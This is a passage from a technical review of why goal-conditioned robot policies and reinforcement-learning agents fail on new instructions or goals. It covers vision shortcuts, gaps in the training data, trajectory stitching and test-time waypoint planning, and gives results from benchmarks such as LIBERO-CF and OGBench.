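| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 remained fairly successful without any instruction, except on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. A robot that performs one of the ten tasks regardless of the instruction would succeed about 10% of the time, and both models succeeded at almost exactly that rate. π0 did much worse without instructions. It may rely on them more, or an empty instruction may disrupt its behavior.

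To test whether VLAs follow the instructions they do get, Yu Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, which gives them new instructions in familiar scenes. Its 50 tasks are all physically feasible, but the models had little or no training on them in those scenes. For each attempt, the researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and whether the robot completed the task. They also recorded the same two results for the task the model had originally learned in that scene. These are averages over the benchmark, in percent:

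| Model | Touched instructed object | Completed instructed task | Touched trained task's object | Completed trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

The robots usually did the old task, and often did it well. Yu Fang and colleagues call this a vision shortcut, meaning that the model infers the task from the scene and relies too little on the instruction. This looks much like goal misgeneralization, but when a robot does the old task, we can't tell whether it could have done the new one.

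One way to find out is to remove the temptation. In one of LIBERO-CF's four suites, Yu Fang and colleagues took away the object that the trained task required and repeated the same instructions. Average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%. π0.5 improved from 24.4% to 54.4%, and OpenVLA-OFT from 1.1% to 14.4%. The networks' weights hadn't changed, so a missing skill can't explain all the original failures. (Removing an object may also have cleared the arm's path, which would make some tasks easier.)

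Yu Fang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the instruction's effect. Their method computes the action a_with that the policy chooses when it has the instruction and the action a_without that it chooses from vision alone, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary action. With ω at 1.5, π0.5's success on new instructions rose from 13.2% to 16.8%. It reached 21.7% when a separately trained vision-only network supplied a_without. The researchers note that this technique can't create a skill the model lacks entirely, so the improvement suggests that π0.5 already had some of the required behavior. The improvement doesn't measure the encoding gap, because the method changes the actions rather than the goal input. Most attempts still failed, and the experiment doesn't establish why.

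### Do the two studies conflict?

In INT-ACT, robots appear to understand the instruction but carry it out poorly, while in LIBERO-CF, capable robots appear to disregard it. The scenes probably explain most of the difference. INT-ACT's standard scenes contain only the object to pick up and its destination, so a robot can approach the right object without relying much on the instruction. LIBERO-CF's scenes contain an object that the robot has learned to pick up in that same setting.

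When INT-ACT includes a strong distractor, its results look like LIBERO-CF's. The pretrained π0 approached a carton of orange juice in 87.5% of attempts when the only other object was a plate. When an orange was added, it approached the juice in 1.4% of attempts and moved a wrong object in 78%. SpatialVLA's intention score fell from 100% to 0%. Ordinary clutter had little effect. The pretrained π0's intention score on cluttered scenes averaged 82.9%, but it was 1.4% on the orange juice task and 97–100% on the other five.

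The resemblance holds in the other direction too. After Yu Fang and colleagues removed the trained task's object, π0 touched the instructed object in 92.7% of attempts and completed 51.1% of them. The INT-ACT averages for the π0 trained on one robot dataset are similar, at 89.5% and 48.9%, though the tasks differ, so the match may be partly coincidence. OpenVLA-OFT is still an exception. It touched the right object in only 31.9% of attempts, even with the trained task's object removed.

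Training and scoring also differ. INT-ACT's π0 learned from BridgeV2, a large collection of robot demonstrations, whereas LIBERO usually has demonstrations of only a few tasks per scene, which encourages shortcuts. INT-ACT gives credit for passing within 5 centimeters of an object, while LIBERO-CF requires contact. The looser rule raises intention scores somewhat, but it can't explain why adding an orange nearly eliminates them.

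INT-ACT is therefore evidence that execution is a bottleneck when there is little doubt about which object in the scene to pick up, but it is much weaker evidence that VLAs encode goals well.

Both kinds of failure can occur in the same robot. In real-world tests, Yu Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each of two alternatives. They then gave each instruction ten times. The table shows four of the alternative tasks:

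| Instruction: pick up... | Went for the right object | Succeeded with it | Went for a wrong object | Succeeded with that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cup on the left | 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| the cup on the right | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| the mustard | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| the Pringles | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With the cups, the robot's usual mistake was to pick up the middle cup, the one with 20 demonstrations. The three cups were identical, so it presumably had nearly all the movement it needed. With the Pringles, it usually went for the right object but failed to pick it up, which looks more like a missing skill. The overall success rates, 10% for the left cup and 20% for the Pringles, would not show this difference.

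### Where a grid-world agent ends up

Robot studies sample a few attempts per task, but in a small grid world a researcher can check what the agent does from every starting cell. Dash (2026) did this in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* for agents with a goal-conditioned value function on an 8 × 8 grid, and repeated the training with 20 random seeds.

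With exploration off, the agent's next move depends only on its cell and its goal. For a fixed goal g, each cell s therefore has exactly one successor, f_g(s), so we can draw the policy as a map with one arrow leaving each cell. Following the arrows eventually leads to the goal, to another cell where the agent stays forever, or into a loop. Each of these outcomes is called an attractor, and the cells that lead to it form its basin.

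Dash defines local goal support as the share of the goal's neighboring cells from which the agent steps straight onto the goal:

LGS(g) = (number of neighbors s with f_g(s) = g) / (number of neighbors of g).

An interior goal has four neighbors, so if the agent enters the goal from only one of them, the goal's local support is 0.25. If the support is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from any other cell. It moves one cell at a time, so it has to enter the goal from a neighbor, and no neighbor's arrow points to the goal.

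Low but nonzero support is also a strong warning sign. Dash counted a goal as failed if the agent reached it from fewer than a quarter of the starting cells, and predicted failure whenever local support was 0.5 or less. In the main experiment, 92.1% of the goals this rule flagged did fail (precision), and the rule flagged 92.9% of all failures (recall). Flagging only goals with zero support produced no false alarms but caught just 17% of failures.

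High support doesn't guarantee success, because another attractor may capture the agent before it gets near the goal. One trained agent reached the goal at (3, 4) from every start, but when the goal was the diagonally adjacent cell (4, 3), it got caught in a loop elsewhere from most starts. Across all of Dash's experiments, a single rival attractor dominated in 54% of the combinations of goal and training run, and in those cases the agent reached the goal from only 7% of starts on average. In the main experiment, Dash found 34 cases in which the agent moved onto an interior goal from all four neighboring cells but still failed to reach it from more than a quarter of starts.

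Low local support doesn't establish a missing skill, and capture by another attractor doesn't establish an encoding fault, even though the first can look like a fumbled finish and the second like pursuit of the wrong goal. Any agent in this grid can move in all four directions, so low support can't mean that it is unable to take the final step. An encoder that confused the goal with the cell next door could also produce low support, by sending the agent competently to the wrong cell.

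Capture is just as ambiguous, because the network may be treating one goal as another, or errors in its values far from the goal may trap the agent in a loop that serves no goal. Dash's network takes the coordinates of the state and the goal together as four numbers, so it has no separate encoder that could be the cause. The agents also trained on goals from the whole grid, so both patterns can arise without unseen goals.

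### Assigning each failure to its earliest stage

Researchers can also divide a task into stages and assign each failed attempt to the first stage that went wrong. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, did this for an agent that performs simulated household tasks. The agent first explores a home to record the relevant objects and their locations, then plans from that record. About 2.3% of tasks on the VirtualHome benchmark and 4.5% on ALFWorld failed because the record was incomplete or wrong, for instance when the agent overlooked a fork that blended into a tabletop. In a further 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks, the record was usable but the agent still didn't reach the goal.

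This works well when an agent stores its understanding in a form people can inspect. Policies that choose each action directly from the camera image are harder to diagnose. For such policies, Albinhassan and colleagues attributed failures in 39.8% of ALFWorld tasks to actions the simulator couldn't carry out as intended, and in another 48.8% to not reaching the goal. The second category includes loops, running out of steps and stopping too early, so we can infer little from it about what the agent was trying to do.

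Applying the same method to INT-ACT's averages gives a rough breakdown for the pretrained π0, assuming that every success involved a grasp and every grasp an approach. Of 100 attempts, about 16 never come near the right object, 30 come near it without grasping it, 24 grasp it but don't finish, and 30 succeed. Most failures occur after the robot has approached the right object. But in some of the 24, the robot may have carried the object to the wrong place, which could be an encoding fault.

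Assigning each failure to one stage also hides any later faults. The 16 attempts that never came near the right object don't show whether the robot could have grasped it. Reporting each stage's success rate among only the attempts that reached it helps. Here, about 64% of the attempts that came near the right object led to a grasp. That figure may overestimate how often the robot would have succeeded in the other attempts, since it may tend to approach the right object in easier scenes.

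### Habit can look like intention

All these methods infer a goal from movement, but a robot may reach for an object because it was trained to do so in that scene, whatever the instruction. When Yu Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction in familiar scenes, its grasps still clustered around the object from the trained task. If the instruction had named that object, these methods would have counted those reaches as showing the correct intention.

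An intention score therefore needs a baseline, just as the CoinRun results needed an estimate for an invisible coin. The most useful baseline is how often the robot approaches the same object, in the same scene, when the instruction names a different one. This applies the goal sensitivity of Modirshanechi and colleagues to the attempt instead of the outcome. In the three-cup test, π0.5 approached the middle cup in all ten trials where the instruction named it, which is a perfect intention score. But it also approached the middle cup in 15 of the 20 trials where the instruction named another cup.

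## Checking whether the required behavior was in the training data

When an agent competently does the wrong thing, the training data provide some evidence about whether it can do the right one. If no trajectory contains anything like the required behavior, a missing skill is the more likely explanation. If the data contain every part of the behavior, a fault in the goal encoding becomes more plausible. This check requires no access to the network and no new trials.

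### Auditing the data for one goal

The auditor breaks the goal into the behaviors it requires, searches the training trajectories for each one, and records the states in which those trajectories begin it. For the instruction that defeated π0, to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet, the result looks like this:

| Required behavior | Demonstrations that contain it | Where they begin it |
|---|---|---|
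| Grip the cream cheese | Cream cheese into the bowl | Gripper empty, box in its usual spot |
| Carry it to the cabinet top and let go | Bowl onto the cabinet, wine bottle onto the cabinet | Gripper holding a bowl or a bottle, never a small box |

The data cover both behaviors by name, but they never show the second one from the state in which the robot now needs it.

Yang and colleagues extended this to the rest of LIBERO-Goal. Its six pick-and-place tasks involve three objects and five destinations, which leaves nine combinations that no demonstration shows. They chose five that looked physically straightforward and tried them on four publicly released models, all fine-tuned on LIBERO. The models succeeded in 89–97% of attempts at the six original tasks. These are their success rates on the new ones, in percent:

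| Instruction | π0 | π0.5 | π0-FAST | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle on the plate | 6.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wine bottle on the stove | 2.0 | 77.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Cream cheese on top of the cabinet | 0.0 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Cream cheese on the plate | 4.0 | 24.7 | 88.0 | 0.7 |
| Cream cheese on the stove | 2.7 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

An audit of the LIBERO demonstrations gives the same result for every model, so it can't explain why π0.5 usually gets the cream cheese onto the cabinet and π0 never does. Pretraining may explain part of the difference. These models learned from much larger collections of robot data before they saw LIBERO, and π0.5 may have learned to carry small boxes to high places from that data. An audit that covers only the fine-tuning data can therefore miss skills the robot has.

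The table rules out some explanations. π0-FAST put the cream cheese on the plate in 88% of attempts, so it can grip and carry it. Something else must explain why it succeeded in only 1.3% of attempts to put it on the stove, such as the path to the stove or the model's response to the instruction.

The models also failed in different ways. In 49% of its attempts, π0 completed a trained task with the right destination but the wrong object. π0.5 more often took the right object to a familiar but wrong destination (38% of attempts), for instance by putting the wine bottle on the rack instead of the stove.

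### Shown, learned, and available from the current state

Even if the training data contains the required behavior, the policy may not have learned it. In OGBench's large point maze, for example, GCIVL failed to learn to reach two goals that QRL learned to reach from the same data.

A policy may also have learned a behavior but be unable to start it from the state where the new goal requires it. This may be why the VLAs tested by Chen and colleagues mostly failed at familiar tasks when the instruction changed partway through a different task. Checking the training data only for the names of behaviors would not have shown that anything was missing.

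Absence from the data also doesn't prove that the policy lacks the behavior. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* with 26 simulated robot tasks, 17 of which had goals outside the training data. In one group of tasks, the training data only showed the robot pushing a box around the right side of a table. When the robot had to push the box from the right side to the left, a plain imitation policy succeeded in 25.6% of attempts, while their method, GOAT, succeeded in 69.3% after training on the same data. GOAT also imitates recorded actions, but gives more weight to actions that made good progress and to start-goal pairs whose estimated values are uncertain. Across all the tasks, the success rate of imitation fell from 59.5% on familiar goals to 21.7% on unseen ones, and that of GOAT fell from 90.3%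 to 67.9%.

A simpler experiment in the same work suggests why this is possible. A point that moves freely on a plane can reach any goal by heading straight for it. Clean demonstrations that stayed in the upper half of the plane still showed this rule. An imitation policy trained on them learned it and also reached goals in the lower half.

### Stitching as generalization to new pairs

In those tasks, the goals were new. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, analyzed tasks where every start and every goal is familiar and only their pairing is new. They describe stitching as a form of combinatorial generalization.

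Suppose that several policies collected the data. Each has a hidden context h, such as its own destination, and chooses actions by β_h(a | s). Training takes a state from one trajectory and uses a later state from the same trajectory as the goal. Now pool all the trajectories, discard the contexts, and imitate the result. This gives a single policy

β(a | s) = Σ_h β_h(a | s) p(h | s),

where p(h | s) is the probability that an agent found in state s was following context h. Overall, the pooled policy visits each state as often as the original policies did. But it can switch from one policy's route to another's wherever they cross, so from a given start it can reach goals that none of the original policies reached from there.

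Ghugare and colleagues then compare an agent's success on two sets of start-goal pairs:

(average success on pairs the pooled policy generates) − (average success on pairs from single trajectories).

An agent that stitches perfectly scores about zero. One that handles only familiar pairs has a negative score.

The example has five states arranged in a cross, with state 3 in the middle. One policy always goes up, from state 2 through 3 to 5, and the other always goes right, from 1 through 3 to 4.

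| Start | Goals paired with it in training | Reachable goals never paired with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3, 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | none |

The pooled policy goes up from state 3 half the time and right the other half, so it gets from state 2 to state 4 in half of its attempts. The pair (2, 4) never appears in the training data, and collecting more trajectories from the same two policies would not add it.

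Suppose a network is trained by supervised learning to output the recorded action, given a state and a goal reached later. Every training example that starts in state 2 has the action "up", and every example with the goal 4 has the action "right". These patterns conflict for the pair (2, 4), and nothing in the training objective favors "up", the correct action. Temporal-difference learning, which updates each state's value from the estimated value of the next state, can resolve the conflict. It learns that state 3 is one step from 4 and then, from the recorded move between 2 and 3, that 2 is two steps from 4.

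Ghugare and colleagues trained ten networks on a similar five-state problem using Decision Transformer, a supervised method that predicts actions from recent history and a goal. The three networks that reached the new goal always moved up from the start state, whatever the goal. The other seven failed because they responded to that goal by moving right in every state. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct move from the start state depended on the goal, all ten networks failed. Success on a new pair therefore doesn't prove that an agent can stitch, because it may have taken the right step for a reason unrelated to the goal. An audit can look for such shortcuts by checking whether the state alone predicts the action in the data.

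### New goal labels for old actions

Researchers had used the mazes in D4RL, an older collection of datasets, to test stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test pairs were already in the training data. They built new datasets in which each data-collecting policy stays in its own region of the maze and the regions overlap only slightly. During testing, the agent has to travel from one region to another. Starts and goals are random within each region, so the agent can't infer the right direction from its location alone.

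The Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler supervised method, both performed poorly on these datasets. Neither ten times as much data nor extra layers helped the Decision Transformer much.

The repair changes only the goal labels. It takes a training example with state s, action a and goal g, finds a state close to g in any trajectory, and replaces g with a state that comes after that nearby state in the same trajectory. In the cross, the example "from 2, go up to reach 3" becomes "from 2, go up to reach 4", because another trajectory continues from 3 to 4. This improved both methods on five of six maze tasks. With camera images in place of coordinates, it helped RvS on all four tasks and the Decision Transformer on three, even though the repair judged how close two images were only by comparing their pixels.

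The repair adds no states or actions to the data, so if it works, the data must already have contained enough behavior to reach the goal. However, the agent learns new weights from the new labels, so the repair's success doesn't show that the original policy could have reached the goal with a better input.

Each relabeled example joins only two trajectories. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by using temporal-difference learning to train a generative model that samples states the pooled policy could reach later. An imitation policy then trains on these samples as extra goals. In OGBench's point mazes, plain imitation averaged 31%, Ghugare and colleagues' relabeling raised this to 50%, and generated goals raised it to 79%. Goals from a similar model that learned only within single trajectories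 gave 37%, so the benefit comes mostly from goals that cross between trajectories.

The same pattern held for a robot arm. A policy trained on long recordings succeeded in 44% of attempts at multi-step tasks. When each recording instead contained a single pick-and-place or button press, success fell to 13%, even though checking for individual behaviors would have turned up the same ones in both datasets. Generated goals raised it to 52%.

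Changing the representation can also improve stitching. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to predict the encodings of later states, which gives similar vectors to states that tend to follow one another. The vector for a distant goal then resembles the vectors for places on the way to it, which the policy can already reach. Average success on eight OGBench datasets rose from 26% to 35%, and success in the large ant maze rose from 3% to 19%. This suggests that part of the original failure lay in the encoding. The experiment doesn't measure how large that part was, because the same encoder also processes the current state and was trained together with the policy.

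### Is temporal-difference learning better at stitching?

Temporal-difference learning looks like the natural solution in the five-state cross because the trajectories there meet in exactly the same state. This rarely happens when a state consists of dozens of continuous numbers. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) compared temporal-difference learning with Monte Carlo methods on tasks where agents had to carry boxes around a small grid. Monte Carlo methods learn from what actually happened later in a trajectory and have no explicit way of joining one trajectory to another.

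In one task, the agents trained on moving every box from one quarter of the grid to a neighboring quarter, then were tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With a single box, the temporal-difference method, DQN, succeeded almost every time, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the test than in training. DQN did worse with more boxes and never succeeded with four.

The likely reason is that the agent practiced each half of the task only from starting states in which the boxes were together. A safe solution moves all the boxes to a neighboring quarter, then moves them all again to the final quarter. If the agent takes one box to the final quarter early, the boxes are spread across the grid in a way that never occurred in training.

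In another task, the agents trained with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. They can solve this task while staying in familiar states. DQN performed almost as well in testing as in training, and most of the Monte Carlo methods dropped only slightly. A larger value network reduced the drop for both, and network size mattered more than the choice between DQN and Monte Carlo.

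Ghugare and colleagues gained nothing from extra layers, but their experiment differed in important ways. They enlarged a network that imitates a fixed dataset, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged one that estimates values, in agents that gathered 500 million steps of their own experience. An agent that gathers its own experience can also move the third box by accident during training. Hindsight relabeling turns that accident into a training example for the supposedly new task, so an audit would have to check the agent's logs as well as the task design.

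### Sixteen combinations with every part demonstrated

Yang and colleagues built an audit into the design of their cube-and-plate experiment. Only the four same-color combinations out of 16 have demonstrations, 50 each, but these include picking up every cube and placing something on every plate. The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, CRAFT, on two π models (π0 and π0.5) and on GR00T N1.7. The table gives success rates on the 12 undemonstrated combinations, in percent, with the π models in the same order throughout:

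| Training method | The two π models | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8.4 and 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Separate skills, run in sequence | 25.7 and 12.7 | 13.1 |
| CRAFT | 84.2 and 64.3 | 72.1 |

On the four demonstrated combinations, CRAFT scored 94–99%, nearly as high as full fine-tuning.

No demonstration carries a cube from one quarter of the table to another, because each cube starts in the same quarter as the plate of its own color. For example, "Place it on the green plate" always begins with a green cube near the green plate. This gap would be easy to miss in a list of skills. CRAFT's results show that a pretrained model can learn the missing behavior without new demonstrations.

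CRAFT gives the part of the network that produces actions a skill representation, computed from the image and the instruction, and a state representation, computed from the image alone. During training, it changes the instruction paired with an image. For example, the image may show the gripper carrying the blue cube to the blue plate, while the new instruction names the green plate. No demonstration supplies the correct action for this combination, so CRAFT combines the skill representation from the altered pair with the state representation from a real demonstration of placing a cube on the green plate, and trains the network to predict the action recorded in that demonstration. The skill representation therefore has to come to mean "place on green" even though the image suggests blue.

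A companion exercise changes only a later part of the instruction. While the robot is still reaching for the blue cube, a new destination shouldn't change its next action, so the network has to keep predicting the original one. Both exercises matter, and for GR00T, success on new combinations was 12.1% without the companion exercise and 72.1% with it.

In one respect this is a repair to the goal encoding, because the training signal from altered instructions passes through the action module without changing its weights. But CRAFT trains everything in one stage, and those weights do change through imitation of the demonstrations and through a signal that teaches the network to treat skill representations from different demonstrations of the same skill as interchangeable. With these two signals alone, GR00T reached only 6.1% on new combinations, so the altered instructions are essential. However,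 the action module kept adapting to the changing representations, so it is no longer the same module as in the policy that failed. A cleaner test would hold the original action module fixed and train only its input.

Running separate skills in sequence did not show whether the models lacked a skill or had entangled goal encodings. The researchers trained each model on individual segments, such as "pick the blue cube", and then gave it the required instructions one after another. Success stayed at or below 25.7%. The models may have been unable to place a cube from a position where that placement never started in training. Or they may still have moved to the blue plate on seeing a blue cube in the gripper, since the segments preserve that association.

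Other comparisons suggest that full fine-tuning leaves the instruction with too little influence on the model's actions. When the researchers changed only the plate color in the instruction and kept the image the same, the fully fine-tuned π0.5 predicted nearly the same movements. With CRAFT, the predicted movements separated by color. One of the π models reached 46.3% success on new combinations after LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights in the vision-language part. Adding Yu Fang and colleagues' method, which amplifies the instruction's effect on the action, raised this to 66.5%. The LoRA model must therefore have learned more than its ordinary success rate suggests. The other two models stayed below 7% with the same method.

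Some combinations are also harder than others, even when every component was demonstrated. With CRAFT, π0.5 put the red cube on the green plate in 90.7% of attempts, compared with 30.7% for GR00T. In a longer task that adds pressing a colored button, CRAFT's success rate on new combinations ranged from 31.9% to 62.6% across the three models, while that of full fine-tuning never exceeded 1.1%.

For each method, Yang and colleagues tested six checkpoints on the new combinations and reported results from the one that succeeded most often. This probably inflates all the simulation results somewhat, but it can't explain differences this large. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts at new combinations after full fine-tuning and in 43 of 60 with CRAFT. Each version succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at the demonstrated combinations.

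### Having a model list what the robot lacks

In all these audits, people decided which behaviors a goal requires. *InSight* (Wang, Osterberg and colleagues, 2026) gave that job to a vision-language model. This model divides human demonstrations into short labeled movements, called primitives, such as "close gripper" or "lift upward". A VLA then trains on each primitive separately, with its label as the instruction. Given a new task, the vision-language model writes a plan and flags every primitive the plan needs that isn't in the VLA's vocabulary.

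The robot then practices each flagged primitive using a simple controller, which attempts it as a movement along or around one axis, with the direction and distance that the vision-language model proposes. The VLA performs the rest of the plan. When the whole task succeeds, the system adds the new segment to the training data. When the demonstrations showed a block being picked up and placed, the system identified rotation as the additional movement needed to flip it. After 246 successful rotations in 479 attempts, the retrained VLA flipped the block 75% of the time, compared with 80% for a VLA trained on human demonstrations of flipping. On a real arm, 20 successful examples of each task were enough to reach success rates of 92% for twisting a bottle cap and 96% for pouring.

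Dividing the demonstrations into labeled segments also enabled the VLA to stop after a requested primitive. A VLA trained on whole demonstrations never did so in 16 trials and carried on with the rest of the task, while one trained on the segments stopped correctly every time. Both were trained on the same movements, so the difference came from how their instructions divided those movements.

InSight identifies missing primitives by comparing labels, and it doesn't record the states from which each primitive works. In one experiment, the demonstrations showed a robot opening a drawer, and the new task was to close it. InSight reused "move gripper to the drawer handle", which was already in its vocabulary, and flagged only the push as new. But every demonstration of that approach began with the drawer closed. With the drawer open, the arm still reached the handle, but its learned stopping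 signal became unreliable, and it sometimes pushed the drawer partly or fully shut. Wang and colleagues had the vision-language model check periodically whether the movement was complete. This let the robot collect 70 successful pushes in 82 attempts, and after retraining it closed the drawer in all 25 test trials.

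## Giving the agent intermediate goals

An agent may fail to combine the parts of a route even when its training data contains all of them. In the chaining test, the experimenter freezes the policy's weights, replaces the distant goal with a series of nearer ones, and sees whether the agent now reaches the goal it missed. In the corridor of rooms, an agent that never gets from A to F would receive the goal C, then E, then F. If it reaches F, the frozen policy could already produce the behavior needed for the whole route. With a VLA, the nearer goals would be instructions, so an experimenter might change π0's instruction once the arm has gripped the cream cheese.

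### One policy, with and without a planner

*Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) describes a planner that chooses intermediate goals automatically. The planner uses the agent's learned values to estimate the distance between states. It takes states from the replay buffer, the agent's store of past experience, and links any two whose estimated distance is below a maximum. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the shortest path through these links from the start to the goal, and the agent heads for the first waypoint on that path.

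In two simple mazes, the policy alone reached nearby goals but usually failed at distant ones. With the planner, the same policy reached goals over 100 steps away with little drop in success.

They also trained an agent on camera images from 100 simulated houses and tested it in 22 others. In each new house, the system first collected 1,000 random observations for the planner to use as waypoints. The agent then reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away, compared with under 20% without the planner. At 20 steps, the figures were 40% and nearly zero. The agent could evidently make short trips in unfamiliar houses. But the observations also gave the planner a rough map that the policy alone didn't have, so part of the improvement may come from knowing the layout.

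A planner like this depends on accurate distance estimates. If the network estimates that two distant states are close, the shortest path will go through that false link, as if the agent could teleport. Eysenbach and colleagues call these links "wormholes" and made them rarer by combining the estimates of several networks. Their system performed just as well when they replaced its policy with the one from an older graph-search method that did worse overall. The older method therefore failed because its distance estimates were less accurate, not because of its policy.

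### When waypoints make no difference

Some agents gain nothing from waypoints. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy planning-invariant if it acts the same way toward a distant goal as toward a waypoint on the way there:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = PLAN(s, g).

PLAN is any procedure that picks the waypoint. The definition doesn't require a good planner or a good policy. A policy that moves at random is perfectly planning-invariant because it ignores its goal.

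Myers and colleagues proved two results about agents that always choose the action with the smallest distance d to the goal, in environments where actions have predictable effects. The distance must be a quasimetric, which obeys the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g), but can give different values for the two directions of a trip, as on a one-way street. The first result is that for any planner that picks waypoints on shortest paths under d, a planning-invariant agent of this kind exists.

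The second result is that if such an agent acts optimally for every start and goal less than c apart, it acts optimally for every start and goal. A goal less than 2c away has a waypoint less than c away, and the agent already takes the best action toward that waypoint. It takes the same action toward the goal, so it acts optimally for goals up to 2c away. Repeating the argument extends the range to 4c, and so on. An agent that manages every short trip but fails at long ones is therefore probably treating a distant goal differently from the waypoints on the way to it.

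Real agents are planning-invariant only to some degree. Myers and colleagues define η as the fraction of its success rate that an agent keeps when the distance to the goal doubles. On a simple navigation task, a method designed around the triangle inequality had an η of about 0.8, while several others had about 0.5. Waypoints made less difference to the first method than to the others. Even with an η of 0.8, an agent loses about half its success rate when the distance doubles three times.

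An agent that learns a distance obeying the triangle inequality can still need waypoints. In OGBench's giant ant maze, QRL's learned distances violate the inequality in under 1% of cases, and then by only about a thousandth of a step. Yet after training on short trips, QRL reaches the test goals 2% of the time without waypoints and 52% with them.

### Test-Time Graph Search

Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2026) report that result in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, where they added a planner to frozen OGBench agents. Their method needs no further training, only the agent, its learned values and a small sample of its training data.

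It first converts values into distances. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount of γ, a state d steps from the goal has the value

V = −(1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ), so d = log_γ(1 + (1 − γ)V).

This works much better at short range. With γ = 0.99, overestimating the value by 0.01 shortens the estimated distance to a goal 20 steps away by about a hundredth of a step. The same error makes a goal 1,000 steps away look about 120 steps closer.

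The method then samples 4,000 states from the training data, about 0.4% of an OGBench dataset, and estimates the distance between every pair. A link shorter than a threshold τ has a weight equal to its estimated length. A longer link of length D has a weight of D × 1000^(D/τ). With τ = 24, four links of 12 steps have a total weight of 48, while one link of 48 steps has a weight of 48 million. The search therefore uses a long link only when no chain of short ones is available.

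Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path once per episode. At every time step, the agent receives the farthest waypoint ahead of it that appears to be within T steps, where T is usually 2τ. If none is that close, it receives the next waypoint on the path. Once the final goal appears to be within T steps, the agent receives that instead.

These are the success rates, in percent, in the three giant mazes, for agents trained on the short trips of the "stitch" datasets:

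| Maze | HIQL alone | HIQL with search | GCIQL alone | GCIQL with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.0 | 80.9 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Ant | 1.4 | 78.6 | 0.0 | 32.7 |
| Humanoid | 4.4 | 78.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

HIQL and GCIQL had trained on distant goals, because they drew 30% of their training goals at random from the whole dataset. But no single recorded trip in the data went from the test start to the test goal.

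HIQL already chooses its own intermediate goals. Since giving it better ones raises its success so much, its original failures came mostly from choosing poorly, not from an inability to walk.

The waypoints don't have to come from the agent's own values either. When Opryshko and colleagues used the straight-line distance between body positions, which ignores walls, HIQL still succeeded 83.0%, 60.2% and 72.6% of the time in the point, ant and humanoid mazes. The graph contains only states from the training data, and the penalty keeps most hops short, so even this crude distance usually produces a usable route.

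### When the data offer no waypoints

On OGBench's manipulation tasks, graph search hardly helped. GCIQL improved from 50% to 52% on a task with drawers and other objects, and from 12% to 13% on a 20-button puzzle. It stayed at 4% on stacking three cubes and at 10% on the 24-button puzzle.

Opryshko and colleagues attribute this to a lack of recorded states between the start and the goal. To detect the problem without running the agent, they propose the largest hop ratio:

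ρ = (longest hop on the planned path) / (estimated distance from start to goal).

A path of ten equal hops has a ratio of about 0.1, while a path that covers half the distance in one jump has a ratio of at least 0.5. For GCIQL, the ratio was 0.04–0.22 in the mazes and 0.46–0.62 on the manipulation tasks. A ratio of around 0.4 separated the tasks where search helped from those where it didn't.

The ratio uses the agent's own distance estimates, so a high ratio doesn't prove that the training data lack intermediate states. The data may contain useful states whose distances the value function overestimates, and a poor goal encoding could cause that error.

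The planner can also use only recorded states. For the 24-button puzzle, a sample of 4,000 states is unlikely to include the patterns of lights between a particular start and goal. A person could still write those patterns down and give them to the robot as goals, one at a time. The robot might succeed, since each step is a single button press. So the flat results on manipulation don't show that the robot lacks the skills.

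### What a successful chain establishes

In the giant humanoid maze, search raised HIQL's success from 4.4% to 78.1% without changing its weights. With the right sequence of goal inputs, the frozen policy therefore succeeds at least 78.1% of the time, so the skill gap is at most 21.9 points even if the reference agent never fails. The policy must have been able to walk and turn from most of the states where it received a new waypoint, and the encoder must have represented most of the waypoints well enough to guide the policy.

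The sequencing gap and the encoding gap together account for the other 73.7 points, but the chaining test can't determine how much each contributes. Separating them would require finding the best single input to hold fixed for the whole trip.

When the agent succeeds with intermediate goals, its encoding of the final goal works at short range, because on the last stretch the agent normally receives that goal, encoded in the usual way, and reaches it. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of the original failure, that the agent encodes the goal badly from every state. The encoding may still be poor from far away, because HIQL's encoder takes the current state as input along with the goal.

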